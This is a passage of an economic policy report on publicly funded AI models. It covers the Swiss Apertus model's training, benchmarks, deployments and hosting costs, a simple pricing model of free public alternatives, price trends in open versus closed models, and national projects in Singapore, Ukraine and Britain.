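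Apertus's developers also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developers used a method called Goldfish, which ignores about 2 percent of the tokens during training, so the model never learns a passage without gaps. In tests on 10,672 passages from old books, the model closely reproduced only 22. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which appear all over the web in slightly different versions, so the model can fill a gap in one copy from another.

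Both versions carry the Apache 2.0 licence. To download version 1.5, users must also agree to an acceptable-use policy and share their contact details, according to the model's download page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), a review by a research group in Dublin, gave the project's public summary of its training data a C for transparency, largely because the developers said they had used web crawlers but did not describe how.

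### Version 1.5 against other downloadable models

For version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, the team continued training the existing models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report that the larger model trained on 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion, in addition to the original 15 trillion. The models now accept images and audio, and can take in about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. They also have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason before answering. In a further round of training, the team rewarded them for correct answers to problems whose answers a computer can check.

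The table gives the team's own test scores, in percent, with thinking mode off. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen are all open-weight models.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
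| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Version 1.5 scores higher than its predecessor on all six tests, and its mathematics score nearly doubled. It still trails Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that Meta released in December 2024, on every test. Gemma and Qwen also score higher than Apertus, with fewer than half as many parameters. On the science questions, which have four possible answers, Apertus scores only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The foreign models score higher even on the test of Swiss knowledge, which the Apertus team wrote.

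The smaller model compares better with others of its size. It outscored Qwen3.5 9B on following instructions, 87.1 percent to 84.3, but scored lower on general knowledge, 70.5 percent to 83.7.

Strict data rules probably explain part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose SEA-LION project adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says truly open developers have to give up some data, which hurts performance. But Apertus improved greatly at mathematics between the two versions under much the same rules, so lack of training must have mattered too. OLMo 3.1, which is also fully open and has fewer than half as many parameters, scored 65.3 percent in mathematics, well above Apertus, though its developers may not have applied such strict opt-outs.

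Apertus is relevant to the American argument that a public model could show lawmakers what is feasible. It shows that a developer can respect opt-outs retroactively and still produce a usable model, but not how much doing so reduces the model's quality.

### Translation

Apertus comes closest to its rivals in translation. Xu and colleagues tested the small Apertus model on Swiss government texts in German, French, Italian and English, using an automatic quality score out of 100. In all twelve translation directions, it came within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 31B, which is about four times its size. But the scores were close overall, and even the weakest model tested was never more than 2.5 points behind Gemma. Xu and colleagues did not test the leading closed commercial models or DeepL, a widely used translation service.

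In Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, the small Apertus model is clearly better than the models the team compared it with. Bilingual reviewers rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. Apertus 1.5 averaged 77 out of 100 and Apertus 1.0 averaged 52, while two other European models scored below 4. The reviewers were team members and their professional contacts, but that cannot explain so large a difference. Apertus did much worse in Swiss German, scoring 34 for the Bern dialect and 28 for the St. Gallen dialect.

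The update did not help every language. On an automatic test of translation from English into Serbian in Cyrillic script, the small model's score fell from 54.9 to 8.2.

### Who uses it

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one organisation can download a model many times without using it. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred modified versions. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own equipment to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for changes in politicians' positions (CSCS, 2026).

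The best-documented deployment is in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton whose staff translate many confidential documents. They may use online services such as DeepL, but must remove personal details by hand where data protection rules require it. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy, a local company, adapted the small Apertus model to run in the canton's data centre. The company trained the model further on translation examples in several stages, ending with manual translations and human feedback.

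In Artificialy's own tests, the small model scored 90 percent before this extra training and 94 percent after it. The large Apertus model scored 92 percent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 percent, apparently without such training. The extra training therefore mattered more than the choice of base model, and Llama might have done as well with the same training. The canton then planned to test the tool with about 100 employees who translate every day and use their feedback to improve it.

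Apertus replaced Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, in a product that Artificialy already supplied. Artificialy, a private company, kept its customer, and the public model helped it sell its services. Mistral probably lost little revenue, since it had already released Mixtral's weights. If anyone lost sales, it was more likely an online service such as DeepL, because staff no longer need to prepare confidential documents for it.

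By contrast, Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had not used Apertus in any client project by the time of Swissinfo's review. It had tested the model in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and declined more often when it lacked information, but the sources did not always support every part of an answer, which Liip considers the most important requirement. Some errors came from the surrounding software, which in one case failed to retrieve the latest population figure. Liip does offer Apertus 1.5 as an option in TextMate, its tool for correcting and translating text, where users can easily see and fix mistakes.

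### Who pays to run it

Apertus's weights are free, but running the model requires chips. The canton of Ticino installed its own, so its taxpayers cover the cost. Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers on its AI platform, and at least one other commercial host charges for it by the token. CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics, so public money pays for both the model's training and their use of it.

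People outside Switzerland can use Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility, an international project that hosts publicly built models. The project set aside 115,000 GPU-hours for Apertus in September 2025, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That is enough to run about 160 chips all month, and would cost $230,000 at the rental price assumed above. The project credits Amazon Web Services, other cloud companies and public institutions in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia with making this possible. By July 2026, people could also chat with the small version 1.5 model without logging in, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

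A free service that depends on partners for computing power can run short of it if they lose interest or if demand grows quickly. Amazon is also one of the largest investors in commercial AI, which makes it an odd company for a public alternative to rely on. But anyone can move the weights to another host, so Apertus users are better protected than customers of a closed model.

Current AI, a partnership founded at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, wants to build a complete public product and is trying to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years. Its first result is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus and took seven weeks to build, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person, shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and deletes all their data on request. Current AI chose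 Apertus for its openness, governance, documented origins and range of languages. These are sensible reasons for a public project, but most people choosing a chatbot probably care more about the quality of its answers.

### How the quality gap limits the effect on prices

A simple economic model shows how much a free but weaker alternative can lower prices. In it, each buyer values an AI model of quality s at θs, where θ measures how much that buyer cares about quality and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. One private seller offers an AI model of quality 10 with no running cost.

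If there is no alternative, a buyer pays the price p whenever 10θ is at least p. The share of people who buy is 1 − p/10, so the seller earns p(1 − p/10). Revenue is highest at p = 5, where half the people buy and the seller earns 2.5.

Now add a free public model of quality 6. Choosing the private model instead gains a buyer only 10θ − 6θ = 4θ, so the share who pay falls to 1 − p/4. The best price is now 2. In general, with private quality s and free public quality g, the price is

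p = (s − g)/2.

Half of the people still buy the private model, and the other half, who previously had nothing, use the free public one. The public model thus cuts the private model's price by 60 percent without taking any of its sales.

If the private model then improves to quality 14 while the public one stays at 6, the price returns to 4. It would have been 7 without the public model, so each buyer still saves 3, but this is a smaller share of the price than before.

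| Quality of private model | Price with no public model | Price beside a free model of quality 6 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| 14 | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 26 | 13 | 10 | 23% |

In this example, the free public model does not weaken the seller's incentive to improve, but it reduces the income the seller has to cover its existing costs. Improving from 10 to 14 raises the seller's earnings by 1 in both cases, from 2.5 to 3.5 without the public model and from 1 to 2 with it. A company with fixed costs of 1.5 would stay in business without the public model and close with it.

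The private seller's price falls less if users must pay to run the public model. If hosting costs 1 per user, the seller's best price rises from 2 to 2.5. The work of setting up the model, adapting it and correcting its mistakes would raise that price further, because it can make a free download a weak substitute for a finished product.

### What Apertus can do to prices

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimated that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This fits Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, which compared it to Meta's Llama 3 of 2024. A two-year gap gives Apertus little influence on what frontier developers can charge for programming, science or long autonomous tasks. Many buyers in these markets would not use it at any price, and stronger free models from private firms put more pressure on prices.

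The gap matters less in routine translation, where a better model has limited room to improve the result. If the best commercial translator has quality 10 and Apertus has quality 9, the price in the example is 0.5, and it stays low as long as commercial translation has little room to improve. For Romansh, Apertus may be the better product, although the team's comparison did not include the strongest closed models.

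Confidential documents can produce a similar result even when the commercial model is much better. If having to remove names lowers the value of an online service from 10 to 7, and Apertus has quality 6, the seller can again charge only 0.5. But this advantage comes from running the model locally, which Ticino could already do with Mixtral. Apertus added documented training data. Rudi Belotti, who heads user support at the canton's computing centre, called this an important reason for switching, since a public administration should use ethical software.

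No published account of Apertus's first year reports that a commercial supplier lowered its prices in response. Swissinfo's review covers downloads, deployments and complaints but mentions no price cuts, and neither do the developers' announcements. Suppliers could still have lowered prices in private contracts. Evidence would most likely come from a Swiss public tender for translation in which a company improved its offer because the buyer could use Apertus instead.

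The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. It could narrow the gap, but commercial models will also have improved by then. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Because Apertus trails those models and isn't meant to compete with them, it is unlikely to push their developers to move faster. It could still speed them up slightly by publishing useful methods. In one early experiment, a design by Hernández-Cano and colleagues matched a standard model's training performance with 30 to 40 percent fewer tokens, and any developer is free to copy it.

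## Free models from private firms: what a public model adds

Private companies already give away models that are much stronger than Apertus. Anyone who claims a public model would lower commercial prices therefore has to show that it would do something these free models don't.

### How far the free models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have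 reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

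The measured lag of open models also depends on whether developers have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. They can also train it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, recounts Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3. If the free models depend on distillation, closed developers could slow their progress by blocking it.

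Even a ten-month lag is less than half of the two years that Magnolfi estimated for the first version of Apertus.

### What free models did to prices

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025 and charged about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model. The table compares later open-weight models with their closed rivals. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, first for text sent to the model and then for text it returns. The October prices come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the others from Taboga.

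| Date | Open-weight model | Price | Closed model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 / 2.19 | OpenAI o1-preview | 15 / 60 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3 / 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3 / 15 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 / 25 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 / 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 / 10 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 |

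The price difference between open and closed models has nearly disappeared, partly because the best open models became more expensive. Kimi K3 cost almost seven times as much per output token as R1. Closed models also became cheaper between July and October 2026, with prices falling by a fifth for Opus and by more than half for Sol. These cuts may have been a response to Kimi K3, but the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI was also selling a model called Astra by then, so Sol may have become a lower-tier model in its range.

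Closed developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks and open models in 10.5 percent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed the same marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that the price of a given level of quality fell by about 70 percent a year, because new models offered more for the money.

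Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks. Newer models from rival firms take about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounts for almost none of it.

Buyers were slow to move to cheap open models until 2026. In 2025, these models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores, yet Demirer and colleagues found that open models handled less than 30 percent of tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace. Taboga estimates that the share handled by closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Traffic to those closed models still almost tripled because the whole market grew so fast. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so companies with negotiated contracts have probably moved more slowly.

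A low price alone attracts few buyers from a different model. *State of AI (2026)*, another study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when several hosts sell the same open model, a host charging 10 percent less gets slightly over 10 percent more use. A cheap public model would therefore need to be close in quality to the models it is meant to replace.

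The clearest report of a discipline effect comes from China. *Token Economics for LLM Agents (2026)* repeats an industry claim that DeepSeek has "anchored" Chinese prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. The claim is second-hand and includes no price series, so it is weaker evidence than the marketplace data.

### Separating competition from falling costs

Prices were falling long before R1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law (2026)* reports that the median price for a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. It dates the break in the trend to May 2024, eight months before R1. Demirer and colleagues also find that the sharp fall in posted prices came between mid-2023 and early 2024.

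In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They measured the cost of reaching a given test score, which accounts for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Between April 2024 and November 2025, this cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year for the models offering the best value.

The study then used open-weight models as a comparison group. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, so the price of using one should stay close to the cost of running it. When that price falls, the main reason should be better hardware and software. Closed models benefit from the same improvements, but their developers can also cut their profit margins. If closed-model prices fall faster, the difference is a rough measure of competition.

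Suppose the prices of closed models fall by a factor of 6 in a year, those of open models by 4.5, and the cost of hardware by 1.5. Software then accounts for a factor of 4.5/1.5 = 3, and competition for 6/4.5 = 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues' actual estimate for software was about 3, and they found that it mattered much more than hardware or competition. They also saw one sudden price drop among mid-capability closed models but not among open ones, which suggests that competition sometimes lowers prices in bursts.

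This method probably understates what open releases contributed. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, so hosts' margins may have shrunk too, and the method would count that as technical progress. Developers also learn from techniques that open projects publish, and the method counts the resulting gains as better software. However, the competition factor includes rivalry among closed developers, which would exist without free models. A public model that repeated known techniques could be given little credit for either part.

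### Why a weaker public model changes no price

Under the formula from the Swiss case, a seller's best price is half the quality gap between its model and the best free one. If the best paid model has quality 10 and a private firm gives away one of quality 9, the best price is 0.5. Adding a free public model of quality 6 does not change that price, because everyone who wants a free model picks the better one.

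The 9 and 10 are roughly in line with the scores in December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was 92 percent of Claude Fable 5.2's. But the comparison is loose, because an index of test scores doesn't measure what buyers would pay. A small public model would be cheaper to run than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Google and Alibaba have free models that are also cheaper to run and that outscore Apertus.

The public model matters when people can't use the private one, or when it has become the better of the two.

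| Situation | Paid model | Free private model | Free public model | Price without public model | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm gives away a strong model | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Some buyers cannot use the free private model | 10 | None | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Free releases stop and the frontier moves on | 14 | 9 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The public model passes the last free release | 14 | 9 | 11 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

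The second row applies only if the seller can charge those buyers a separate price. The public model then raises their surplus from 1.25 to 3.5. If there were a one-in-ten chance of this happening in a given year, the public model's expected value as insurance would be 0.225 for that year. The third row is less favourable because firms that stop releasing new weights can't remove old ones from other people's computers, so a public model has no effect on prices until it outperforms the last free release.

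Crowding out should also be judged against the free models that private firms already release. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Z.ai's parent company, Zhipu, fell by 35 percent and those in MiniMax by 17 percent, while Alibaba's fell by less than 1 percent. Taboga cautions that other news also moved markets that week, but suggests that firms with little to sell besides a model were the most exposed. A national startup that sells only a model already competes with free models of this kind. A weaker public model would take few additional sales from the startup, though it could still take engineers, chips or government contracts.

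A weak model would not speed up the race much either, though a strong one might. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out, and Opus 5 quickly took first place on the index that Taboga uses. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold models back until a competitor releases one, but no public evidence confirms this.

### When a public model would add something

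Private firms could stop releasing free models. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without releasing the weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses of an existing model in national AI projects, and that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen.

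Other companies have filled the gap so far. OpenAI and NVIDIA released open-weight models in 2025, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Each has its own commercial reasons, which could change. Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that releasing the weights allowed K3 to spread on other companies' computers. If Moonshot had plenty of chips, it would have less reason to release its weights.

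Xu and colleagues explain more generally why developers restrict openness. Open materials make a model easier to adapt, which attracts customers, but customers can reuse some of those materials when they move to a rival. A developer that expects to lose its customers anyway may as well be fully open and charge a high fee before they leave. When keeping them is worthwhile, it withholds some materials. If a government then requires full openness, a developer that had been charging a low fee to keep customers may stop trying to keep them and raise its fee. Funding a public alternative avoids this problem but costs far more than passing a rule.

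Building a public model is a poor response when firms close their models for safety reasons. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". In Meta's internal review, the model's biological and chemical capabilities had crossed the company's high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied. A public laboratory that built an equally capable model would have the same reason to keep the weights private.

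Legal restrictions can also prevent a government from using a free model. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. For a ministry that avoids all Chinese models, the best free option in December 2026 was Ergo, which was six months behind the frontier, compared with three for the best free Chinese model. Ergo would still be much better than most public models. The case for a public model is stronger where a law or a security service also rules out American models.

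Language is a more common need. Apertus translates into Romansh far better than the other models its developers tested, and Sweden trained GPT-SW3 because early versions of ChatGPT handled Swedish and other Nordic languages badly. Commercial developers can close such gaps, but they are least likely to do so for languages with few speakers. The benefits of public spending on translation may also last longer than those of spending on programming. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of programming use halves in nine weeks, while its share of translation use does not decline.

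Some buyers need to know what data a model was trained on. Most companies that release weights say little about this, although NVIDIA has published data and training recipes for some of its Nemotron models. A public developer could publish both routinely, as the Apertus team largely did. A public administration may also need a supplier it can hold liable, which it doesn't get by downloading a model. But a government could meet that need by contracting with a company that hosts someone else's open model, without training its own.

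### Whether open models need public money

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that releasing model weights for free will not give most people access to AI. Someone must still pay for chips, further training and the software around the model. Feedback from users, which helps developers improve a model, is scattered among many hosts. A company can also change its licence or stop releasing models at any time. Tan and colleagues want public money to fund running and adapting open models as well as training them, under institutions that answer to the public. Tan and Vincent both belong to the Public AI Network, so they have a stake in this proposal.

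Some critics object that companies already offer cheap or free AI. Advocates of public AI reply that users have no say over these services and can lose them at any time. They think regulation can prevent some harms but can't guarantee access. Critics also say public projects are inefficient. The advocates cite GPS and the internet in response, and add that public money could support existing nonprofit projects.

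Rich private companies trained all the strongest open models, according to Tan and colleagues, who are responding to the claim that open source will catch up if people are patient. As of May 2025, people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B, both from nonprofit groups. These figures show how much the open ecosystem depends on a few firms. They also show that users prefer the firms' models, which is a problem for any public replacement.

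The argument about access has held up badly, at least for software developers. By late 2025, more than twenty companies were hosting some of the same open models, and many undercut one another. A public host that charged for access could do little to reduce profit margins further, and a free one would mainly take these companies' customers. Public funding makes more sense for uses that the companies neglect. For example, researchers who study a model's internal workings need a kind of access that ordinary hosts don't sell. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly supported American project, provides it.

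Their warning about supply has held up better. They wrote in 2025 that companies like Meta could stop releasing models, and a year later Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. But public money would replace the lost models only if it produced something about as good. Cost may not be the main obstacle, since a mid-sized government could afford what Z.ai spends on research computing. But the government would also need engineers like Z.ai's, and would have to keep paying every year to avoid falling behind.

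### Whether the Chinese models are state-backed

The best open-weight models come from China. If the Chinese state paid for them, they would be the strongest example so far of public money putting pressure on commercial developers.

Taboga describes three kinds of state support for Chinese AI firms: state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing infrastructure, and vouchers that make computing power, data and model services cheaper. He gives no amounts for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. He warns against treating a low price or a low reported training cost as evidence of a subsidy, because the effects of good engineering, commercial strategy and public support are hard to tell apart.

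General support of this kind doesn't make a particular model state-backed. Proving that a model is state-backed would require company accounts showing, for instance, that vouchers covered a large share of its training bill or that state funds supplied much of the money its developer spent. Without that evidence, it is more accurate to call these developers private firms with an unknown amount of state help.

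Moonshot also behaves like a profit-seeking firm. It charged close to frontier prices for Kimi K3, and soon afterwards was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. In a mixed oligopoly, it would be one of the private competitors.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless classify China's approach as "state-corporate fusion", in which the government keeps close control over private companies. That control could affect foreign users even if the state did not fund the models. Beijing could encourage companies to keep giving away weights so that Chinese models spread abroad, or it could tell them to stop. In that case, a foreign government that had built its services on Qwen or Kimi could keep using the versions it had already downloaded, but would need another source for newer models.

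## Singapore, Ukraine and Britain: national models for secure supply

Singapore has already built national models on Qwen and on several other companies' models. Ukraine is adapting one of Google's models to Ukrainian, and a British startup plans to train a model on a public supercomputer. Singapore mainly wants AI that handles Southeast Asian languages, and engineers who know how to make it. Ukraine and the British project put more weight on control, so that no foreign company or government can switch off a service they depend on.

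### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national programme hosted by the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. The country's National Research Foundation funds SEA-LION through a S$70 million scheme (about US$54 million), according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. The scheme also funds a second family of models, MERaLiON. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, said in his *Opening Remarks* at the SEA-LION Summit 2025 that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

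AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, a small model, from scratch and built every later version on another developer's model. The table combines AI Singapore's project guide, *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, with later announcements by team member Montalan (2026) and the technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

| SEA-LION version | Starting point |
|---|---|
| 1 | None (trained from scratch) |
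| 2 | Meta's Llama 3 |
| 3 | Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 |
| 4 | Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, Switzerland's Apertus |
| 4.5 (May 2026) | Alibaba's Qwen3.6, Google's Gemma 4 |
| 4.8 (September 2026) | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 |

Singapore's team was already using Gemma, and it released version 4 on Gemma and Apertus as well as Qwen. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) therefore overstated the change by presenting version 4 as a move from an American supplier to a Chinese one.

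*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built version 3. The team first trained two existing small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on another 200 billion tokens, of which 55 percent were in Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent were in English and 20 percent were computer code. A model trained only on new material tends to lose older abilities, and the English text helped prevent that. The team next trained the models on 16.8 million examples of instructions with good answers. It then merged several related models, combining their parameters into one model, to recover abilities that the earlier steps had weakened.

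Foreign models also generated much of the instruction-training data. The second round used about 7.3 million examples, including 5 million in Southeast Asian languages that larger Gemma and Qwen models generated.

All this takes very little computing. The Llama version needed about 10,000 GPU-hours and the Gemma version about 17,000, based on the training times that Ng and colleagues report. The main training run for the larger Apertus model took 6 million. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for Apertus, the Llama and Gemma versions would cost $20,000 to $33,000 each. Experiments, data collection and salaries are extra, and probably account for most of the programme's budget.

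AI Singapore measures the results with SEA-HELM, its own set of tests for the region's languages. The table gives average scores out of 100. The team revised the tests between the two reports, so the first two rows can't be compared with the last two.

| Base model | Score before adaptation | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 46.1 | 51.6 |
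| Nemotron 3 120B | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The gains are large, and both version 3 models also improved on their bases in English. In Tamil, the Llama version went from 15 to 44 on one group of language tasks. But the choice of base still mattered, since the adapted Llama scored only 6.5 points above Gemma 2 as Google had released it. Ng and colleagues compared their models only with open models of under 10 billion parameters, so a Thai company can't use their results to decide whether to prefer SEA-LION to the best closed model.

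Some weaknesses of a base model remain after adaptation. For version 4.8, AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, the part that cuts text into tokens, because replacing it would have meant changing other trained parts of the model. For the same text in Khmer, Lao or Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. At the same price per token, a Khmer document would cost about five times as much to process. *SEA-LION-v4.8* adds that more training data may bring diminishing returns when the tokenizer fits a language this badly.

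Evidence of use is limited. He Ting Ru, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked in February 2026 what measures the government used to judge the programme. The digital ministry's reply, MDDI (2026), named two users of the SEA-LION and MERaLiON families, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Indonesian technology group GoTo. It gave no figures for use, savings or prices. The first benefit it listed was that Singapore's engineers had learned to build and adapt models.

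### Ukraine's Syayvo

Ukraine's digital ministry and Kyivstar, the country's largest telecom operator, agreed in June 2025 to build a national model, which the public later named Syayvo ("radiance"). Kyivstar pays for it and leads the technical work, while the ministry contributes documents and coordinates experts and training data. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* reports that the state will receive the finished model and that no public budget money is going into it at this stage. Without public funding, Syayvo is a national model but not yet a state-backed one.

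The developers are adapting Gemma, but accounts differ on which generation. *Український ШІ «Сяйво» знову відкладають* (2026), a June news report, names Gemma 4, while InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) still names Gemma 3 in August. Unlike AI Singapore, the team is also adapting the tokenizer. It is collecting text from about 90 institutions, and the state archives alone have supplied more than 10 terabytes, some of it on paper. The ministry wants to use Syayvo in the government services app Diia, in a school app and to analyse legislation. After the handover, it plans to publish the model and the Ukrainian datasets for anyone to use.

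Syayvo's launch has slipped repeatedly. Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* says the first version was due by December 2025 and then by the end of spring 2026. In June 2026, the team was still finishing a trial model of 4 billion parameters, which it was using to practise every step before paying for the larger one. In August, the ministry planned to complete a test version by the end of the year and open it to the public in January 2027. On 9 November, according to InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026), the developers were still recruiting volunteers to check machine-read documents against the original scans. Syayvo had not launched publicly by then, although Главком's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026) reported a closed test in June, probably of the trial model.

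Private finance did not make the project fast. Much of the remaining work is on the archives, and more chips would do little to speed that up. Even if Syayvo opens in January 2027, it will have taken 19 months. Google has moved from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 in that time. The cleaned-up archives should stay useful longer than the model, because the team can reuse them with the next base model.

### Britain's two plans

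In November 2026, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a roadmap for a medium-sized open-weight model, with the first build scheduled for late 2027. The roadmap commits no public money because it comes from a research centre, and today's free models could fall well behind newer ones in the year before the build.

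*Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier, private project called Lumen Sovereign, a model planned by Cosine, a startup barely three years old. BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and several other large companies have signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it. Cosine will train it on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. If the government charges little for that computing time, Lumen could count as state-backed, even though a private company leads it and would presumably sell it.

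Cosine calls Lumen a frontier model, which is hard to believe at this level of spending. When Cosine announced the project in June, the prime minister pledged £400 million for domestic computing. Under its 2026 computing budget, OpenAI would spend that much in about four days. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, but many researchers and companies will share it.

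The companies that signed the memoranda have not necessarily agreed to buy anything. At almost no cost, a bank that joins can learn what a British supplier might offer and mention it when renegotiating with an American one. That could lead American suppliers to offer slightly better terms before the British model exists, though no bank has reported getting them.

### Why an adapter is a weak rival

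Mixed oligopoly theory assumes that a public producer and its private rivals take sales from one another. A public body that adapts a company's model is partly that company's customer and partly its distributor.

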